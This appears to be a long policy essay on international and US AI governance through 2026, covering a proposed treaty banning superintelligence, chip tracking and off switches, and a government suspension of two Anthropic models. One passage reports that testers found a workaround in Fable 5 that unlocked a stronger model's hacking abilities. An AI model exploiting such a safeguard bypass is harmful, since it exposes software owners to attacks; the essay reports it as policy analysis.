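The usual claim that China would refuse a ban is a guess, because the United States hasn't asked for one, and the leaders' public statements don't fit it. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump rejected global rules on AI and Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi did not offer a ban, and he gave up nothing by calling for cooperation in general terms.

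### Would China cheat?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this worry in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat, because it would be killing itself. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies, but they think those odds are badly wrong.

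So their answer works only if leaders become almost as certain as they are. Scher and colleagues ask for less, and say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a treaty. That may well be enough to make both countries prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but it might not stop one of them from cheating, because leaders have taken risks this large before. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he blockaded Cuba anyway. A leader who believes the other side is already cheating has even more reason to cheat, because keeping the treaty would no longer remove the danger and would only mean losing the race.

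Each side would therefore need to be able to detect cheating by the other. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors and spies would easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit in 29 days and repeat GPT-4's training in about 19 months, but it would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, the scale that leading companies had reached by early 2025. Cheating on that scale would gain little unless the site's researchers also found much more efficient methods.

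The draft is weaker on inspecting suspected violations. Article X gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. They could easily adopt that rule, though China and the United States might then both refuse to sign. Even with the stronger rule, no member of the convention requested such an inspection in its first 25 years.

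### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Supporters of a treaty point out that rival countries have controlled dangerous technology before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine do, and most historians partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members.

The nuclear treaty, however, let five countries keep their weapons, which gave them a strong reason to stop others from getting any. A ban on superintelligence would require the two strongest countries to restrain themselves. The nuclear treaty could also survive failures, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs outside it and the world survived. For Scher and colleagues, even one superintelligence anywhere would be unacceptable, so a ban with the same record would be a complete failure, even though that record counts as a success for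 nuclear weapons.

American treaties with the Soviet Union are a closer precedent, because the great powers limited their own weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed a class of missiles and allowed inspections at former production sites for 13 years. The United States left in 2019, saying that Russia had broken the treaty. But neither side lost business by scrapping those missiles, whereas giving up AI chips could mean losing revenue. A finished model is also a file that a thief can copy and send over the internet, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

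AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them depend on ASML's machines, whereas uranium ore exists in many countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for the proposed ban, because it forbids a whole category of weapon to everyone and sends inspectors into private factories. Members have declared 97 production sites. Syria joined in 2013 but used chemical weapons afterwards. Most armies had also found poison gas unreliable, so they gave up little by renouncing it, whereas countries would give up more by renouncing AI. The worst precedent is the convention against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 before secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. That convention had no inspections, so its failure supports MIRI's proposal to use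 inspectors rather than rely on trust.

### What exactly would be illegal?

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory could safely test for that ability, so the draft relies on its compute limits. Anyone who exceeds them without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This makes the ban enforceable but extends it to many systems that nobody thinks could destroy humanity.

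Politicians have since made the word "superintelligence" even vaguer. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 meeting to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), though China described the agreement differently. Two months later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that Americans had just invented superintelligence (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Someone who uses the word for existing AI will think a proposal to prohibit superintelligence would ban products like ChatGPT.

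Compute limits also become less effective as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft requires no report below that level. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

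Lowering the limits every year, as Miotti proposed, would eventually bring home computers under inspection. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict the research instead. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but they are right that a treaty that caps compute and leaves methods free will fail within years. They can't show that the restriction would hold. Most researchers want a legal job, and a ban on funding and publishing would slow them considerably. But a few people with ordinary computers could still think of a better method, and a government that wanted one could hire them in secret. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most improvements help large models far more than small ones, the treaty would stay effective for longer than the threefold figure suggests.

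The draft has another weakness, which will get worse the longer a treaty is delayed. It mostly restricts training and allows people to run existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models were not obviously good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. They say that once models are good enough, a treaty must also control their use, which is harder to monitor and more intrusive.

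### War by treaty

Article XII allows "protective actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Members should normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. A member that attacks must explain its actions publicly and stop when the threat ends, and other members promise not to retaliate.

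Scher and colleagues say that governments would do such things anyway, and that clear rules make a miscalculation less likely. They mention the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, the countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would mean little to a government whose data centres had been attacked. The legal basis is also thin, since a training run is not an armed attack and the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

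The threat of force makes most sense against a small country that defies both superpowers. It is much less credible between the superpowers, and the draft's two-member council leaves nobody to judge their disputes. The treaty is no more dangerous than having none if Scher and colleagues are right that frightened governments would attack anyway, but if they are wrong, Article XII creates a new excuse for war.

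*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed relying on such threats without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one country bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, at first through spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Each country would hold back because it knew its project would not survive. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

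Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project doesn't require a treaty. But nuclear deterrence works because an attack is obvious and the punishment comes afterwards. With AI, a country must strike before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about what is happening inside a data centre, and there is no agreed point at which an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. It may start a war over an ordinary training run, or wait until it is too late. Sabotage also only delays a project, and the victim can move its next one underground. To make the threats stable, governments would have to agree on red lines and let each other see enough to know that nobody had crossed them, which is a good part of what they would have to negotiate for MIRI's treaty.

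### The benefits forgone

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They try to limit the damage by keeping existing models in use and letting the technical body approve larger training runs for purposes like medicine and self-driving cars. But they say the halt could last for decades, and that some of the advances it prevented might have saved lives.

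Whether a ban would save lives overall depends heavily on the size of the risk. As a rough calculation, suppose that a ban removes a 10% chance of extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 820 million lives on average. About 62 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, the ban would save more lives than it lost for the first 13 years. If superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of them, that period would be about 130 years. But if the chance of extinction were 0.1%, the 130 years would fall to 16 months.

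The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for the ban, and the possibility that the ban fails, which would weaken it. People can therefore reasonably reject the treaty if they think the risk is tiny, or accept very large sacrifices if they think it is 10%, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk.

### What governments have done

No government has signed a treaty to prohibit superintelligence. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a national ban. Heads of government called for more restraint at the United Nations in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

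Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Shortly before their meeting in Shenzhen, about 100 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty between the two countries, and the organisers announced rallies in some 20 cities, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. The two leaders did not negotiate one. They reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest result was an agreement that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

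The United Nations also wants a shared framework for managing AI risks rather than a ban. Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on one at a summit in Barbados in November and said the aim was not to stop innovation, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. He wanted the framework by 2027, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

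MIRI proposed working towards its treaty in stages, because it did not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. The US and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The agreements of 2026 resemble the first steps of that plan, but two governments would also make such agreements if they wanted to avoid accidents while racing as fast as they could.

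## 2025 and 2026: chip tracking and the charge of a surveillance state

The United States and China could not trust a treaty limiting AI training unless each knew where the other's chips were and what they were being used for. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which proposed a detailed way to find out. Its proposal, Plan A, is a story in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would let companies build AI as capable as the best human experts before pausing.

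The group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors individually gave it a 3–15% chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. They also estimated a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Plan A and the "global panopticon"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on Plan A, listed its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and allow inspections, and customers would need further permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Software on the chips would eventually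 let either the United States or China stop the chips at any time. Companies would not be allowed to train new open-weight models after 2030.

The technology writer Ramez Naam said these rules violated "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepted that the plan's aims were anti-authoritarian but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian", as quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that states had enabled more of history's horrors than companies had. He added that Plan A's checks would catch a country breaking the deal but not officials abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes his criticism at length. Others called the plan a "global panopticon", which made it sound like the cameras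 Bostrom imagined everyone wearing.

Naam also doubts that AI will improve fast enough to escape human control, but said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that it will. Much of the dispute over such rules comes from disagreement about that risk, since few people would accept them to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

Alexander replied that Plan A would treat AI chips much as American law treats addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the rules. He conceded that the drug rules create a lot of paperwork and occasionally cause crippling shortages, and that bans on drugs like cocaine have led to unannounced police raids. He guessed that Plan A would put chipmaking among the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries.

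Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine such as Xanax in a state database, whereas Plan A would not record who uses a laptop, so it is less intrusive in that respect. But Plan A would give two governments the power to make AI chips stop working, which no official can do to medicines.

### Chip factories

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory because so few companies make them. Inspectors would compare a factory's output with its sales records, which requires no new technology. They would learn a lot about the company's business but almost nothing about private individuals.

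Alexander guessed that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He also says that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, or about 3% a month, so about a month of falling prices would offset a 3% increase. If his guess is roughly right, cost is a weak objection to the rules.

Factory records don't show where previously sold chips are now. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* had already said a deal would need an international chip registry and a way to track chips.

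### Chip buyers

A buyer can resell chips or ship them abroad, so a registry soon goes out of date unless someone checks where the chips are. One way to check is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known location. The reply carries a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, so a smuggler could not pass it off as being nearby.

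However, a thief who extracts the chip's secret key can use another device to answer in its place. Timing also gives only a rough distance, so it may not show which side of a border a chip is on. The check shows where a machine is, but not who is using it or why.

In May 2025 two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report possible smuggling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered alternatives to checking location with timed signals, such as regular audits at the buyer's site.

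The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that built-in location checks could make chips easier to hack. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says timed signals protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". Both could be right, because a feature that gives the government very little information may still have a security flaw.

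The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as a former congressman noted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November 2026 by saying it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips. This suggests tracking is feasible when the customer cooperates. Smugglers would try to disable the software, but investigators could treat a chip that stopped reporting as a clue.

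### How tracking reached the defence bill

Smuggling scandals helped the Chip Security Act advance. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

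In October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She reportedly had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The affair strengthened support in both parties for tighter chip controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). China called the espionage allegations unfounded (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

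By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, agreed to include all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy the final version of the Chip Security Act. Congress still had to pass the package, but it had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

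Supporters presented the bill as a way to stop Chinese smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would advance Trump's AI plan, according to Capitol Releases. Republicans who would reject a treaty to slow AI could therefore support chip tracking, one of the tools such a treaty would need.

### The January 2026 conditions

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department set conditions. These included third-party review and a limit linked to US sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Trump also tied his approval to a 25% fee.

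Alexander gives a longer list, in which chipmakers must identify their customers, make sure those customers identify their own customers, and certify that the chips will be physically secure. An outside laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than reported. The customers must also promise not to disclose the weights of any model they train on the chips without telling the US government.

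Alexander pointed out that, as far as he knew, nobody who called Plan A dystopian had objected to these conditions. That is a fair complaint about critics who ignored the conditions. But the conditions apply to sales that the US would otherwise forbid, whereas Plan A would also cover American companies buying chips for domestic use.

The conditions were hardly tested in practice in their first months. By 11 May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped. The checks also don't address the main objection to the sales, that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI. Tang and Tran concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the H200s would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

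### Data centres

Even if inspectors know where a chip is, they don't know what it is doing, because a hall full of chips used to train a model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

Chips could produce signed records of their work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that these records could show how much compute a job used, its data and its training technique. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds that chips could certify that a model had passed a safety test without revealing anything else about it. They could also block the training of a model above a compute threshold unless the developer had a licence.

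This technology is much less mature than registration or location checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how such a system might work, but it is a working draft with a request for experts to find its mistakes.

Plan A would also use network taps, which record data passing between machines. As in compute accounting, inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs on a trusted computer. If 1% of the recorded jobs were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false job about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), even if the data centre had run millions. But a sampled job might contain users' private messages or a company's secrets, so the trusted computer would have to reveal nothing except whether its results matched the recorded ones. Without that protection, Naam's worry about unreasonable searches would be justified.

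Krier objected that the taps would give the state a new power. The AI Futures Project replied that the government can already see inside data centres, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see too. This reply overstates what the government can easily do today. A commenter pointed out that a president who uses existing powers loses political support and may be blocked in court. A permanent tap would remove much of that restraint. In the same discussion, a member of the project conceded that Plan A would involve governments more in AI, and that this was a downside for anyone who expected them to misuse the power.

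### The off switch

Both Nvidia and the Chinese government have objected to hidden controls in chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had security weaknesses that would let someone track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that they did. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should never have "kill switches", because hackers would try to use them. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read private messages. The government abandoned it after researchers found flaws and the public objected.

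Reber's argument is much stronger against off switches than against location checks. Someone who stole the keys to an off switch could shut down AI systems that hospitals and banks depend on, whereas defeating a location check lets someone hide a chip. The Chip Security Act would require tracking but not an off switch. Plan A would start with crude switches and replace them with cryptographic ones when the technology was ready.

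Customers might also avoid chips that a foreign government could shut off. The former congressman writing in Townhall recalled that he had voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, and that foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts. He used this precedent to argue against the chip bills, but it is a stronger argument against off switches.

According to Zvi, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers a switch that stops everyone's chips to one that a government can aim at people it dislikes. He is right that the first is harder to abuse, because a government that used it would lose its own AI too. But the agreement would need clear rules on who could use the switch and when. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no real procedures for making decisions.

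### Cloud customers

A developer who rents chips never appears in a register of buyers. The US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres with Chinese customers dealt with part of this problem. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that an operator may need a licence even for chips it already has, if it starts renting them to a Chinese company. The House has also passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips.

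These rules rely on customer checks, which collect names, ownership records and the amount of computing rented. Alexander compared them to banking rules, and said that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. Further monitoring isn't harmless just because banks already watch their customers, but the chip rules affect far fewer people. Renting enough chips to reach the November rule's limit, about 760 H100s, would cost over $18,000 a day even at $1 per chip-hour.

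### Researchers

MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid some AI research and let officials interview researchers. Plan A would instead make companies publish their training methods. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous lines of research, and the public could see the evidence for each ban. Plan A would expose companies' trade secrets but require much less surveillance of individual researchers.

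A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted stricter limits because researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the harm.

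Publishing better methods lets people with fewer chips train dangerous models, but governments that keep the methods secret have to monitor what researchers tell each other. Plan A tries to avoid this dilemma by slowing the discovery of new methods. It would also give companies less reason to look for them, since rivals could copy whatever they found.

### Home computers and open models

Alexander's main answer to fears about home computers is that ordinary devices are very bad at training large models. He says the largest successful training run spread over many sites reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and Alexander concludes that nobody could do this secretly.

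Alexander is right for now, but both figures apply only to a single moment. If training methods improved threefold a year, a group limited to 0.1% of today's largest training run could match today's best models in a little over six years. At that rate, the 5–10% of phones and computers would fall to about 0.06–0.12% after four years, or about four to seven million devices if the world has six billion. Criminals have secretly taken over millions of computers before, though mostly for jobs like sending spam, which don't require the machines to exchange huge amounts of data. Alexander's conclusion will hold through the 2030s only if better methods arrive slowly or home devices remain too poorly connected.

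He also concedes that the rules might eventually reach consumer products. He expects the world's consumer computing power to reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s if current growth rates continue. As that point approached, he says, governments might tax the devices or require chips that cannot train AI. Some Astral Codex Ten readers feared restrictions built into their own computers. Such restrictions need not involve surveillance, but they would still limit what people could do with them.

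The ban on new open-weight models would affect people sooner. They could keep the models they already had, and nobody would search their computers. The AI Futures Project argues that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code. Alexander says the ban would be a real loss of freedom, and worries that a government might adopt it without making companies publish their research. He suggests that companies may stop giving models away anyway if training one costs $10 billion, but then the ban would be unnecessary.

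### Chatbot users

AI companies do the most personal monitoring. In August 2025, OpenAI described a policy, not required by any statute, of sending some conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the attack, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should report users.

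Alexander used the case to argue that people already live with the kind of surveillance they fear from Plan A. He exaggerates when he says chatbot users are reported "if you say anything wrong", because OpenAI did not report the shooter. But he is right that employees can read private conversations and decide whether to involve the police. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but it generally doesn't stop a company from reading its customers' messages.

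Plan A would require consumer chatbots to keep no data, which would give users much more privacy. It would also make it harder for a company to notice a threat that emerged over several conversations, or to give the police the messages after an attack.

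## 2026: pre-release vetting, the refusal of licensing, and the charter proposal

A government that tracks chips learns very little about what a finished model can do. In spring 2026, after a year of revoking Biden's rules and fighting state AI laws, Trump's officials became interested in models' capabilities too. Their interest followed the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. As Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the debate shifted most noticeably among officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security.

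Whoever finds a software flaw first can repair it or use it to break in. If banks and hospitals get a model like Mythos a month before criminals do, they can fix their systems first. A short delay is therefore easier to justify than it was in the 2023 licensing debate, when nobody could say what would make a dangerous model safe to release.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared vetting AI models to approving drugs. But the order Trump eventually signed didn't make developers prove that a model was safe, and it gave officials no power to refuse one.

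### From 90 days to 30

An early draft of the order would have given the government access to new frontier models for 90 days before release. That wait could use up half or more of America's lead over China, based on Senator Schmitt's 2025 estimate of the lead.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He disliked "certain aspects" of the order, Mitchell reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) also quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

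Accounts of the draft differ on whether it was compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described it as 90 days of mandatory testing, but the scheme in the leaked text was reportedly voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved were pushing to make the scheme mandatory, which may explain the confusion.

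Accounts of who changed the order also differ in emphasis. Mitchell wrote that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, the voluntary framework and the order's restriction to advanced models. Axios also reported that Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for a clause ruling out licences. Trump already opposed rules that might slow American companies, so he may have needed little persuading.

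### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June without a ceremony. The order directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

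A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may let officials examine it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. Crowell & Moring describe the 30 days less exactly, as coming before public release.

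The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump revoked. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's selects models by what they can do, which avoids relying on a compute threshold that becomes outdated, and lets officials test the models directly. But developers don't have to take part, and outsiders can't judge whether a classified test picks the right models. The tests also cover only cyberattacks, so the NSA could overlook a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen.

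Under the clause Baasch wanted, nothing in "this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The clause covers only one section of the order and leaves officials' powers under other laws intact, so Fenwick overstates it by describing it as barring the government from making the scheme compulsory. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers.

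### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had two new models, Fable 5 for the public and the more capable Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a US government directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

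The directive applied inside the United States because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever it happens. To exclude foreigners, a company must know each user's nationality, which few websites ask for. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks. Such checks would apply know-your-customer rules to chatbot users rather than to people who rent chips.

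The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around the safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Amazon wouldn't discuss the details. If this account is right, officials had evidence of a specific problem but left it out of the letter, so Anthropic couldn't answer it directly.

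According to Anthropic, the government cited "national security authorities". The Commerce Department's export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's regulations let it notify a single company by letter that the company needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that a letter is unconstitutional, but it can't simply ask a judge whether the letter is reasonable.

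It was also unclear whether the Act applied. Someone abroad who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights, and Commerce had advised that selling computing power to foreigners was not an export.

Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Commerce let it give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but the department's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The more dangerous model therefore came back first. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers began to regain access the next day. Under new safeguards, Anthropic passes some cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return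 and Fallout*.

The controls lasted 18 days, though some press reports called it a two-week suspension and others a three-week one. Bove described the outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

### A licence in all but name?

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* called the export-control power a "kill switch". It argued that no new AI law would matter if officials could bypass it with "arbitrary enforcement letters".

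The letter also makes the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's order harder to refuse. A developer that skips it knows that Commerce can cut off its foreign customers in an evening, and in practice probably its American ones too. The developer may also want to sell to the government, which Fenwick notes is a significant customer for many of these companies. So the review has some of the force of a licence, and the security commitments that ended the Fable 5 suspension look much like licence conditions.

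The pre-release vetting lacks the protections that a licensing system gives applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. It also protects the public less than a licence would, because a developer willing to take the risk can release a model first and argue its case afterwards.

How much developers feel this pressure is hard to judge from one case. The voluntary framework didn't exist in June, so Commerce can't have been punishing Anthropic for avoiding it. The suspension shows that the government is willing to stop a model, but not that other companies submit theirs out of fear.

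### An exemption, a stalled plan and an accord

The framework followed in August and exempted open-weight models, even though pre-release review is more useful for them than for closed models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, but the developer of an open model can't withdraw it once the weights are public.

Supporters of the exemption can answer that officials will usually have seen the same abilities in closed models first, though perhaps only a few months earlier.

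A draft plan for a self-regulatory body for the AI industry stalled. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, but it works because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI body could do little to a company that left.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. The provision for an external auditor goes beyond California's SB 53, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

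### Who could stop a model

Several proposals would put the power to stop a model into law. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill that relies on court injunctions. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, combines government standards with an emergency power. In October Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed requiring every AI company to have a federal charter.

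| | Who can stop a model | On what finding | What review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, as used in June | Commerce Department | A national-security concern, which the letter didn't explain | Very little in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A hearing in the department, then a court once there is a final order |
| ARI's framework | The government | An imminent threat that existing standards don't cover | Prompt review by a court |
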